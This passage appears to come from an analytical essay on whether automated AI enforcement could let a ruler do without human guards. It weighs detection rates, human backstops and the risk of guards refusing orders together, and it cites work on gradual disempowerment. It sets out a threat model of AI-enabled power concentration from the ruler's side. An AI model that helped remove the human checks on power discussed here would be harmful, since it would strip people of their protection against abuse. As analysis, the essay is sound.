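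The evidence that machines improvise poorly comes from cases such as driverless cars stopped by traffic cones and a robot that failed to detect Marines in a cardboard box. Forethought's scenario concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and a force run by such AI might respond to a new tactic faster than human officers could. If so, the premise that machines improvise poorly fails, but the ruler would need to test the force against people who keep inventing tactics to find out.

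Visible failure doesn't always spread beyond the rule that people are breaking. French drivers sped up where speed cameras were broken, yet the government survived and rebuilt the network. A ruler can also censor news of a failure, and a gap in people's thresholds can stop a crowd from growing. But Granovetter's example shows that outsiders can't see these gaps, and Kuran's cases show that rulers can't either, so the ruler would be relying on luck.

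The argument for modest robustness applies mainly to identification and deterrence, while the argument for high robustness applies mainly to holding places and guarding people. A ruler needs all of these done. Delayed fines deter people only while they expect the ruler to remain in power, and they may stop expecting this as soon as a crowd takes the main square. If so, modest robustness isn't enough unless human police hold the square.

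### What a human backstop catches

Human officers notice people the software misses, deal with situations nobody planned for, and sometimes realise that a punishment is absurd. Suppose software catches 80% of people who try to evade it, and an officer catches 70% of those it misses. Together they catch 94%. To match that without the officer, the software would have to cut its misses from 20% to 6%.

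The guard adds much more when a new disguise defeats the software. If the software's detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, the guard and software together still catch 76%, because a human isn't fooled by the same things. A ruler without guards would catch only 20%. This assumes that the guard watches the scene rather than the software's alerts.

Enforcement that relies on guards has its own weakness, because guards can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that if a government antagonises its security forces too much, they may overthrow it or let others do so. The paper warns that automation would weaken both of these limits on government power.

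A few sympathetic guards do the ruler little harm. If one guard in ten always looked away, the pair would still catch 70% of evaders on a day when the software caught only 20%. The danger to the ruler is that all the guards refuse together, perhaps because someone has ordered them to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Granovetter's thresholds apply to them as well, since refusing is safer when others are refusing too.

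Removing the guards therefore protects the ruler from guards all refusing orders at once, but leaves nobody to step in if all the machines fail at once. The ruler could keep a reserve of loyal officers for such failures, but if every machine can fail at once, the reserve has to be large enough to do the whole job. H should therefore count the people needed during such a failure, even if few are normally on duty.
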